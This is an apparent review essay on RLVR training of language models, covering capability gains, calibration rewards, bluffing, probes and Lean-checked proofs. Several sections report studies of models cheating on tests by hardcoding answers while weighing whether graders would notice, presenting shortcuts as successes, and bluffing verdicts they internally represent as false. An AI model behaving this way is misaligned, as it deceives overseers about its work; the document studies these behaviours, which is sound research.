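*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also supports the view that training changes little inside the model. It concludes that RLVR improves behaviour by changing which outputs a model produces, while the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors stay much the same.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a fall in pass@k can hide new abilities. If a model solves a problem in one of every eight attempts on average, its pass@256 on that problem is already almost 100%. Further training on the problem can barely raise that figure, but it can narrow the range of solutions the model tries, which lowers pass@256 on other problems. In one run, pass@1 rose by only 0.4 points between the fifth and twentieth epochs, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

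In the same training setup, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, although more problems changed from solvable to unsolvable. Some of these gains may be due to chance, since a model with a 0.1% success rate on a problem has a 77% chance of failing it 256 times in a row. In a second experiment, which provides better evidence, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight of its attempts had failed, and its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

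With ordinary language models, nobody can be sure which methods the training text contained. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language whose rules replace short strings with single letters. For example, the rules "ae becomes c" and "bc becomes a" reduce "bae" first to "bc" and then to "a". In the first stage of training, the model saw only single steps. During RLVR, it had to reduce long strings to one letter and received a reward if that letter was right. The harder problems needed more single steps than could fit within the model's output limit.

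On the two hardest levels, the base model solved no problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RLVR, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps, for instance by going directly from "bae" to "a". Since Abdulsalam and colleagues knew all the rules, they could check every step with a program, and most of the new shortcuts were valid.

An invalid step that led to the right letter would also have earned the reward. Training the model to imitate its successful attempts produced far more invalid steps than RLVR did. RLVR also learns from failed attempts, which discourages the steps that are more common in them. The result fits Wen and colleagues' theorem.

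Abdulsalam and colleagues found the same effect in Qwen3-4B, a full language model, trained to simplify logical circuits. At four difficulty levels where the starting model rarely solved a circuit in 1,024 attempts, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits within 16 attempts. On seven of nine test circuits, it also correctly used a simplification that training had never required.

These results are less dramatic than they sound because output length was limited. The base model could already do the single steps, and RLVR added a way to compress them. In the artificial language, this worked only if the first stage of training had often shown several reductions in a row. Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that RLVR builds procedures from components the base model already has.

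Several other experiments support a similar position between the two extremes:

- *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that RLVR produced new combinations of skills only in models that already had the component skills. A model that had memorized the combined task gained only reliability.
- *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) removed one form of solution, such as A/B + C, from the training problems of a number puzzle. The base model could write expressions of that form but very rarely used them on the right puzzles, and the trained model learned to do so.
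- *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes experiments by Qin and colleagues in which RLVR mostly made models better at carrying out solutions they already knew how to find. Weak planning still held them back on unfamiliar problems.

The choice of training problems may explain some of the disagreement. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) leaves open whether training gives models new abilities, but finds that hard problems do the most to expand the range of problems a model can solve, though they add little to its average score. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) attributes many of the conflicting findings to differences in how well the base model already suited the task.

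### Whose ability is it?

Even if RLVR creates nothing new and only makes good solutions more frequent, the ability would still be the model's own, as it would be for a pupil who practises with an answer key. The competence view would need only a small revision, since the checker would be helping to bring out a competence instead of supplying one.

Bringing out an ability may also turn it into a competence, which requires a stable disposition to get things right. A base model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has no such disposition. Its pass@1024 of 64% hides this, because someone with the answer key has to pick the right answer out of the 1,024. At large *k*, the score therefore measures what the model and a checker can do together. A trained model that solves the problem nine times in ten hardly needs that help, even if the base model could already take every step it takes.

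A model that reasons correctly on familiar problems may still lack a general competence. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) found that RLVR can teach a model to solve its training task with the intended strategy, but that the same model can switch to a brittle strategy in unfamiliar domains.

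## Can the model tell being right from being accepted?

A brittle strategy does less harm in a model that can detect when the strategy is failing and report its doubt. Ordinary RLVR gives a model no incentive to report doubt, because even an unlikely guess receives more reward on average than "I don't know".

Suppose a model attempts a hard question eight times. It says "I don't know" four times, gives three wrong answers and guesses right once. The lucky guess receives an advantage of +2.65, and every other attempt receives −0.38. The update therefore reinforces the lucky guess and discourages saying "I don't know" exactly as much as a confident mistake.

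### What happens to confidence

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems with a 1-or-0 reward. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A measure of overconfidence, which counts only the cases where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

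These overconfidence figures match the results that Ma and colleagues give for the probability the network assigned to its own output. When they used the confidence the model stated in words, overconfidence fell from 0.426 to 0.363, probably because accuracy rose from 46.4% to 57.4%. But stated confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, fell from 0.609 to 0.532, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

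Ma and colleagues argue that the training method itself causes overconfidence. A model gets the full reward by putting all its probability on a single accepted answer, and nothing in the reward keeps any probability on the alternatives. The model may then answer a slightly different question incorrectly with the same certainty.

### Scoring the confidence as well as the answer

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that accurate confidence pays. The model gives an answer and states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

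$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The squared gap is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts. Here is what a model earns if its answer has a 60% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

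The best report is 0.6. In general, if the answer is right with probability *p*, the average reward works out to

$$p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by stating the true probability. Scoring rules with this property are called "proper". The first term grows with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the separate reward for correctness, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence in it.

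Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on six unfamiliar question sets, including trivia, science and mathematics. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

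| Model | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on unfamiliar sets | Calibration error on unfamiliar sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR with the Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The ordinary RLVR model was wrong on 37% of the HotpotQA questions and 46% of the unfamiliar ones. Its calibration errors equal these error rates, as they would if it had claimed complete certainty every time. Its AUROC was 0.50 in both cases, so its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. When the reward included the Brier score, AUROC was 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the unfamiliar questions. In a second experiment, on mathematics, calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy.

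Telling a model to think about its uncertainty did much less. When Damani and colleagues gave the ordinary RLVR model that instruction, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Training with the Brier score can lower accuracy on harder problems. When Ma and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-8B, accuracy on AIME 2024 was 32.8%, compared with 40.0% for ordinary RLVR. They argue that this happens because confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones, so an update that makes an overconfident model less confident also tends to make its right answers less likely.

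Their remedy is to reward the reasoning and answer tokens only for correctness, and the tokens that state the confidence only for calibration. This brought accuracy on AIME 2024 back up to 41.6%. Across five mathematics benchmarks, calibration error was 0.128, compared with 0.372 for the confidence stated by the ordinary RLVR model.

This remedy's calibration reward uses the unsquared gap between confidence and outcome. By itself, that would make reporting full confidence the best choice for any answer more likely to be right than wrong. Ma and colleagues partly avoid this by comparing the confidence with a mix of the answer's own result and the accuracy of the whole group of attempts.

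*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) asks the model for a second number, its confidence in its reasoning. Training penalizes a gap between the two confidences when the answer is right, and high confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. On six unfamiliar benchmarks, Qwen3-8B's calibration error was 0.48 with ordinary RLVR, 0.22 with the Brier score and 0.17 with the extra penalties. Accuracy was slightly higher with the extra penalties than with either alternative.

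The extra penalties also push the confidence that maximises expected reward below the true probability. If both penalties had full weight, a model with a 60% chance of being right would get the highest expected reward by stating a confidence of about 48%. This may help on unfamiliar questions by offsetting a tendency to overconfidence, but the reward no longer favours stating the true probability.

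### Rewarding "I don't know"

A simpler approach is to let the model decline to answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − (1 − *p*) on average, which beats "I don't know" only if *p* is more than 0.5. A heavier penalty raises this threshold, to 0.75 if a wrong answer loses 3 points.

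Wei and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and gave it search results. For comparison, they trained another copy with a reward of +1 for right answers and −1 for everything else.

| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Two-valued reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

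The two-valued reward almost eliminated "I don't know" answers. The three-valued reward more than halved the share of wrong answers, but accuracy was 3.7 points lower than with the two-valued reward. Wei and colleagues also report a truthfulness score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which rose from 5.3 to 37.2. This score is the average training reward, so a large rise is unsurprising.

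The questions that almost no version could answer give better evidence that the model had learned where its knowledge ends. On these, the model trained with the three-valued reward said "I don't know" 84.5% of the time and was wrong the other 15.5%, while the two-valued version was wrong nearly every time. The model had not just learned to decline more often everywhere, because on GSM8K, which was outside its training, it said "I don't know" only 2.7% of the time and got 84.6% right, slightly more than before training.

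The reward for answering "I don't know" has to be set carefully. When Wei and colleagues raised it to 0.5, the model declined 33.7% of questions and scored lower on truthfulness. When they lowered it to −0.5, wrong answers rose to 26.9%.

### When a model learns to bluff

Any reward for a claim that nobody checks can teach a model to make that claim when it is false. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when this happens. In one of their tasks, a model must decide whether a short Python function is correct. It can say the function is buggy and give an input that makes it fail, which a program can confirm, or it can say the function is correct, which no set of tests can fully confirm.

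The reward pays *r* for a working counterexample, *b* for the verdict "correct", whether or not it is true, and nothing for a counterexample that fails. On a buggy function, "correct" is a bluff that always pays. If the model's counterexamples work with probability *p*, an honest attempt earns *pr* on average. With *p* at 0.7 and *r* at 1, the model does better by bluffing if *b* is 0.8 and by trying if *b* is 0.5. The simplest prediction is therefore that honesty survives when

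$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this in seven conditions, using models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Four conditions used logic puzzles, two used Python functions, and one used school mathematics with a reward for "I don't know". No run that started above the threshold ended in collapse, which they define as at most 20% honest verdicts.

The logic puzzles ask whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. Here the bluff is to claim without proof that it does. For a control, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery, which paid for the honest verdict at random, as often as the model's honest attempts had succeeded before training. The two rewards had the same average value at the start, but below the threshold they led to different results:

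| *pr*/*b* at the start | Runs with a checker that ended at least 60% honest | Runs with a lottery that did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| 0.95 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 1.07 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |

The checker rewarded only valid attempts, so the model got better at making them. In the runs that started at 0.95, the success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.86, which raised the ratio above 1 before bluffs had replaced the honest attempts. The lottery rewarded valid and invalid attempts equally, and the model's attempts did not improve. This is good evidence for part of the competence view, because the model learned something from the checker's verdicts that it did not learn from the lottery's equally generous reward.

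The full condition has another term:

$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

Here *p̃* is the success rate on the questions where the model still gives both verdicts, and *κ* is the pull from questions where the unchecked verdict is right. Because one network gives all the verdicts, learning to call correct functions correct also makes the model more likely to call buggy ones correct. This pull fades as the model settles on a verdict for the correct functions. As a result, runs that started just above the threshold became less honest before they recovered, and in the Python task honesty fell almost to zero.

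Rewarding the honest verdict too much also does harm. When *pr*/*b* was 3, the two code models called only 45% and 52% of correct functions correct, down from 80% and 74%. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a large reward for checked attempts and reducing it once the model has improved. On their harder puzzles, a model trained this way stayed at least 67% honest at a reward that reduced an untrained copy's honesty to between 4% and 15%.

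Most of these thresholds rest on one or two runs, and training lasted at most 200 steps. Available tests were also deliberately left out of the Python reward, so that every buggy function would stand in for one that the tests miss. An update that divides by the standard deviation would have a different threshold.

### What the network represents

When a model wrongly calls a buggy function correct, it may have no information about the bug, or it may represent the bug internally but still output the verdict that is rewarded. In the second case, a better reward or a reading of the network's internal activity might recover the correct verdict.

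Bottman and Oblomkov found the second case in the logic puzzles. Before RLVR, they fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity, to classify whether a statement follows from the rules. They then applied the same probe to ten models that had collapsed into bluffing. Its AUROC was still between 0.92 and 0.99, although the models nearly always answered that the statement followed.

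But the probe's scores had shifted toward "true". Although it could still generally rank true claims above false ones, its original cutoff classified 55–98% of the false claims as true.

A probe trained before RLVR may stop working afterward. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) studied a different distinction, between reasoning and recalling facts, and found that it stayed readable after RLVR. But the direction in the network's activity that encoded it had moved a long way, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.45, where 1 would mean no change.

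*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* also used probes, and found that RLVR barely changes how a model represents arithmetic errors. The researchers planted such errors in a 1-billion-parameter model's reasoning and fitted probes to detect them at 13 points during RLVR. For one kind of error, the probes' AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 with no clear trend. The model's accuracy rose by only 3.3 points, so there may have been little change to find. Probes also show only that information is present, not that the model uses it.

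Other researchers have tried to predict from a model's hidden states whether its answer will be right. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a probe that predicted, before the model wrote any code, whether its program would pass the tests. The probe's AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for a prediction based only on the length of the question. But the probe was trained on test results, so it may have predicted whether the program would pass the tests rather than whether it would work.

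Such signals may also reflect how hard a question looks. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe predicted eventual correctness from the first 48 tokens of reasoning with an AUROC of 0.758, but surface features of the text did about as well across questions. Damani and colleagues' linear probe on the final layer of their ordinary RLVR model had an AUROC of only 0.55 on HotpotQA.

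A model's stated confidence can sometimes separate its right answers from its wrong ones as well as a probe does. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained with a form of RLVR to forecast news events. The model's stated confidence was too high. Forecasts it gave with a confidence of 0.93 were right only 70% of the time. A probe's estimates were better calibrated, with an error of 0.044 compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence. But both had an AUROC of about 0.76, so the probe was no better at telling right forecasts from wrong ones.

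The model's reasoning trace was less informative than the probe. When Sarfati and colleagues removed a news article that strongly influenced a forecast, in 23% of cases the forecast changed but the reasoning did not. The probe predicted the direction of 84% of such changes.

### Do models recognise their own accepted errors?

A model that deliberately takes a shortcut often shows signs of recognizing it. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examines 467 episodes in which five commercial models cheated on programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions. One test required a factorial function to return 100 for the input 5, although the correct answer is 120.

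In 34% of the episodes, the model's reasoning described its own approach as a hack, hardcoding or cheating, and in 35% it considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice. Two of the models reveal only summaries of their reasoning, so the real shares may be higher. *BAITBENCH* (2026) also planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. In 59.3% of 681 runs with reward hacking, the model identified the shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid. In 42.7%, it identified the shortcut and presented it as a success.

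These models could tell being right from being accepted, at least in the episodes where they stated the difference. The figures come only from runs in which a model cheated, so they do not show how often models cheat. They also do not show that RLVR taught the models to cheat.

Models are much worse at recognizing unintentional mistakes that pass the checker. Zhang asked two large models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, to judge whether short Python programs were correct without running them. All the programs had passed the original MBPP tests, but some failed a larger set.

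| Judge | AUROC on a small model's programs | AUROC on its own programs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.894 | 0.617 |
| MiMo-v2.5-Pro | 0.786 | 0.639 |

The two columns cover different programs, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that models cannot detect their own errors. A stronger model's mistakes may be harder for any judge to detect. When each model judged both its own programs and the other's, all the scores fell between 0.592 and 0.639. Zhang could not establish whether the model that wrote a program was worse at judging it than the other model. Even these weak scores may partly reflect an ability to recognize exercises with poor tests rather than to find the bug in a particular program.

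An unintentional bug that passes the tests is quite different from a hardcoded answer. A model that hardcodes 100 as the factorial of 5 usually has the information to give 120. But a model that writes an unintentional bug probably doesn't know its code is wrong, and rewarding candour alone would not give it that knowledge.

### Is stated confidence just another output?

Someone who thinks models learn only to satisfy the checker could object that stated confidence is also an output trained to satisfy a scorer. If a model learns to write 0.6 because 0.6 gets the highest score, that number may reflect what the model believes no better than an answer it learned to give for the same reason.

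The reply is that this scorer gives the highest average score to a model that states the true probability. Even a model trained only to maximize its score therefore has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right, and the estimate that scores best is also the one that informs the user.

A model can be well calibrated without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If it is right on 60% of questions, it can state 0.6 every time and have no calibration error. Training with the Brier score also rewards a model for telling them apart. If the model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 30% chance on the other half, always stating 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 0.9 for the first half and 0.3 for the second gives 0.45. The AUROC of 0.69 in Damani and colleagues' experiment shows that their model learned to make some of these distinctions,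 though far from perfectly.

The results on unfamiliar questions also count against the objection. The scorer had never rewarded the model on these questions, yet the model's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as on HotpotQA. Its confidence was less coherent, however. If only one answer to a question can be right, the confidences a model gives to different answers in separate attempts should add up to no more than 1. The totals came close to 1 on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on unfamiliar questions, as they would if a model were 80% sure of one city in one attempt and 70% sure of a different city in another attempt. Such confidence is useful evidence of competence, but it falls short of reflective knowledge because a number does not give the model access to the reasons for its answer.

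The reply has a more basic limit because the scorer relies on the checker to determine whether an answer is right. If the checker makes mistakes, the best confidence to state is the probability that the checker will accept the answer. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the checker accepts every right answer and 30% of wrong ones. The probability of acceptance is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72, so the model scores best by stating 0.72. If an answer key misprints 933 as 923 and the model has learned to give 923, the best confidence to state is 1.

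## Checkers that cannot err, and questions that have no checker

If a checker accepted every right answer and no wrong ones, it would matter much less whether a model had learned to track the truth or only to satisfy the checker. Proof assistants come closest to this. Developers have no checker for philosophy, forecasts about the distant future or conceptual research, and can only hope that a model's skill carries over from other tasks.

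### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Each step of a proof must follow by a fixed rule from an axiom, a definition or an earlier result. To use a theorem of the form "if A, then B", for example, the author must supply a proof of A, and Lean rejects the file if that proof establishes anything other than A. Lean can confirm that 347 + 586 = 933 by computing the sum from the definition of addition, and it would reject an answer of 923.

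As Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*, a small program called the kernel has to check every proof. It therefore doesn't matter whether the proof's author is careful or honest. If the kernel has no bugs and accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms.

In 2026 that condition became a practical concern. AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and people found several in Lean's kernel and in other programs that check Lean proofs. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless someone asked it to. But if developers used a faulty kernel as the checker in RLVR, an exploit would earn the same reward as a real proof.

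One defence is to check each proof with several kernels written by different people, since these are unlikely to share a bug. Another is to prove that a kernel works. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel with a proof that everything it accepts holds in a model built from set theory. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. The guarantee still assumes that set theory is consistent and that the software that compiles and runs con-leche works properly. To reduce the second risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, whose compiler is unlikely to have the same bugs.

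### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that the points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on a single line, apart from a well-understood family. This limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge published only 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional paper.

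The next day, the communities around Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement was right, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several kernels, including con-leche, accepted it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also checked that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because Lean lets authors add their own axioms, so a file could simply assume the result. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent kernel accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

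Claude's share of the discovery is harder to determine. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's account, in which Alpöge set out to combine two ideas from a simpler problem and found the right setting to try them, and Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The proof relies on a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested using about √*X* lifts for a sum of length *X*. Alpöge expected this suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians.

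Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof without months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. An earlier attempt gives this some support. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that a staff member asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the hypothesis. It failed, although it improved a longstanding result about how many of the zeros lie on the critical line. But that was in August, and Claude may have improved by November. Expert guidance also isn't always necessary for smaller problems. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that Liam Price, who has no advanced training in mathematics, asked a ChatGPT model about an old conjecture, and it found a proof by a method that no human had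 thought of.

### Does a certified proof show that the model knew?

Lean's verdict shows that the theorem is true, but not how the proof was found. It would have been the same if a program had written random code until the kernel accepted it.

Such a program would never have finished. Five days after Alpöge's announcement, Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of the proof that was about 76,000 lines long. Even if each line offered only two choices, there would be 2<sup>76,000</sup> possible files, a number with almost 23,000 digits. Something must have guided the search, though not necessarily the model's own competence.

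Lean can make up for a lot of unreliability in a model when a proof divides into parts. Suppose a proof needs 100 intermediate results, or lemmas, and each attempt at a lemma succeeds independently with a fixed probability. The model can use Lean to check each attempt and retry the lemma until one passes, whereas without Lean it has to get all 100 right the first time.

| Success rate for each lemma | Chance of getting all 100 right without Lean | Average number of attempts with Lean |
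|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> | 1,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 38,000 | 111 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 100 |

All three models would produce equally valid proofs. The first would depend almost entirely on Lean, as the combined-system view would predict, while the third would hardly need it. The second would be good at proving lemmas but would almost never complete the whole proof alone. To tell which one a real model resembles, researchers would need to know how often its attempts failed, but the published checks of the Riemann proof cover only the finished code.

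The table also assumes that someone has already chosen the right lemmas. Lean can confirm that a lemma is true but not that it is useful, and endlessly many true lemmas are useless for a given proof. Proving few unused lemmas is therefore evidence of planning. Anthropic reported that when it had Claude write out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, Claude's agents proved more than 30,000 intermediate theorems and used about 29,500 of them, but they had a published proof to follow. Claude had no such proof for the Riemann hypothesis, so its suggestion about the chain of lifts is better evidence of planning, though the only source is an Anthropic employee's account.

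In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching further ahead than any person could. He says he is not a mathematician, and he used an automatic analysis to sort the proof's steps into fields of mathematics. The steps were spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of the links between steps joined two different fields. Both figures were the highest among the five proofs he compared. This suggests that the search was very wide but also selective, because a search that covers more fields has more useless combinations to avoid.

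A model that can explain its proof gives better evidence that it has access to the reasons, which reflective knowledge requires. So far, people understand only parts of the Riemann proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three stages: an arithmetic estimate about prime numbers, an analysis showing that this estimate rules out zeros on one side of the line, and a symmetry that rules them out on the other. The first stage is the difficult one. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with help from Claude and two other companies' AI systems, but its version of the arithmetic stage rests on 13 hypotheses that it does not prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that also leaves out the crucial arithmetic bound.

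Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the Associated Press that the computer is "way pickier than I am" but that he did not yet understand the proof, as Golden (2026) reports in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*. De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof has to be something people can share, follow and learn from. Their complaint is about the purpose of mathematics and does not cast doubt on the theorem. Nor does it show that the model lacks knowledge, since someone can know a thing and explain it badly. But the case for crediting Claude with reflective knowledge of the proof is weak until Claude or someone else can explain the arithmetic stage.

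### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Lean checks the statement it receives, which may not be the one that people had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

This means that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* does not equal *c<sup>n</sup>*. Fermat's theorem is about positive numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. If developers offered a reward for either proving or disproving it, a model could earn the reward by giving zeros as a counterexample. Lean would be right to accept the disproof, but the disproof would have no bearing on Fermat's theorem.

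A real gap of this kind appeared in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of 290 results does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said the code proved more than that, so this is not a case of a model exploiting bad wording. Still, anyone who heard only that the paper came with a Lean proof could easily think Lean had confirmed the conjecture.

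Mistakes are harder to spot in long statements. The AI company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which states that every finite simple group appears on a known list. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, but a proof rules out only some mistakes. If a faulty definition removed a group from the list, the statement would be false and Lean would accept no proof of it. But if the definition made the list too broad, the statement would still be true and provable, though weaker than the real theorem.

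For the Riemann hypothesis, this gap is very small. The formal statement was in Mathlib when *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described it, the year before the proof, so nobody could have worded it to suit the proof. Few problems have such a well-tested formal version, and some have no settled version even in English. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Paul Erdős stated some of his problems so unclearly that Thomas Bloom, who collects them on a website, had to work out the most sensible reading of each.

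A misstated theorem could be a useful test for models. A model that gives zeros as a counterexample to the Fermat statement has satisfied the checker. If it also notes that the author probably meant positive numbers, it has distinguished the formal statement from the intended one, though Lean gives no extra reward for that.

### Does the skill carry over to unchecked questions?

The Riemann proof prompted people to ask how far such abilities extend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, expects the methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. Williams thinks models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

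Claude greatly underestimated the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Asked how likely one was within 40 days, it answered 0.05% and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Claude later recognized that its biggest mistake was not considering that someone might have asked because a proof already existed. A single failed forecast is weak evidence, and people did not see the proof coming either. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a possible date for an AI-assisted proof. But Claude was also far too confident in its calibration when it dismissed higher estimates.

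Proofs written in ordinary prose, which Lean cannot check, provide some evidence about whether skill carries over from one answer format to another. About 400 of OpenAI's 722 papers came without Lean code. By mid-November, three of these, less than 1%, had been retracted because of a sign error. The true error rate could be much higher, since OpenAI chose what to release and mathematicians had had only a month to read the papers. If most of the proofs turn out to be correct, they will show that a model can produce correct proofs in a format that Lean does not check. That ability may not have come from formal proofs, though, because the model also learned from mathematical prose and another model may have graded its prose proofs during training.

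The evidence from questions with short answers is less encouraging. Damani and colleagues' ordinary RLVR model became much more accurate on HotpotQA but hardly any more accurate on unfamiliar questions, where its calibration got worse. Including the Brier score in the reward improved calibration on those questions, so at least some of the harm came from the choice of reward rather than from RLVR itself.

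A flaw learned in training can transfer to new tasks even when improvements do not. Arunkumar and colleagues trained their models on artificial security policies, then tested them on 14 real ones. The model that had learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features did the same on the real policies, although this was not visible in its overall score. The model trained on the true score had improved considerably on unseen artificial policies but showed no significant gain on the real ones. The real policies were easier, which may have left less room to improve.

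### Does heavy RLVR harm open-ended work?

*The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint*, an essay on Substack, suggests that a copy of a model saved before heavy RLVR might be better at philosophy than the finished model. Its reasons are that RLVR may reduce the range of ideas a model produces, make it less likely to express uncertainty, and worsen its writing in ways that are hard to notice.

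The second reason has the most direct evidence. OpenAI's o3 made up answers to 33% of factual questions about people, compared with 16% for its predecessor, o1. This fits what is known about rewards that give no credit for "I don't know". But the two models may have differed in other ways, and these questions have definite answers. In philosophy, the right response may be that nobody knows or that the question is confused. The essay's author knows of no measurement of whether RLVR makes models worse at saying so.

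The evidence that RLVR narrows a model's ideas is also indirect. Most measurements of variety compare words and phrases, so they could show a loss when a model is only expressing the same number of ideas in fewer ways. Some of the lost variety consists of bad answers. Researchers also described a loss of variety in 2022 in models trained on human ratings, so RLVR is not the only possible cause. The essay's author accepts that RLVR helps with other parts of research, such as checking steps and keeping a long argument consistent. A model from before RLVR might therefore suggest more interesting ideas but be worse at finding their flaws.

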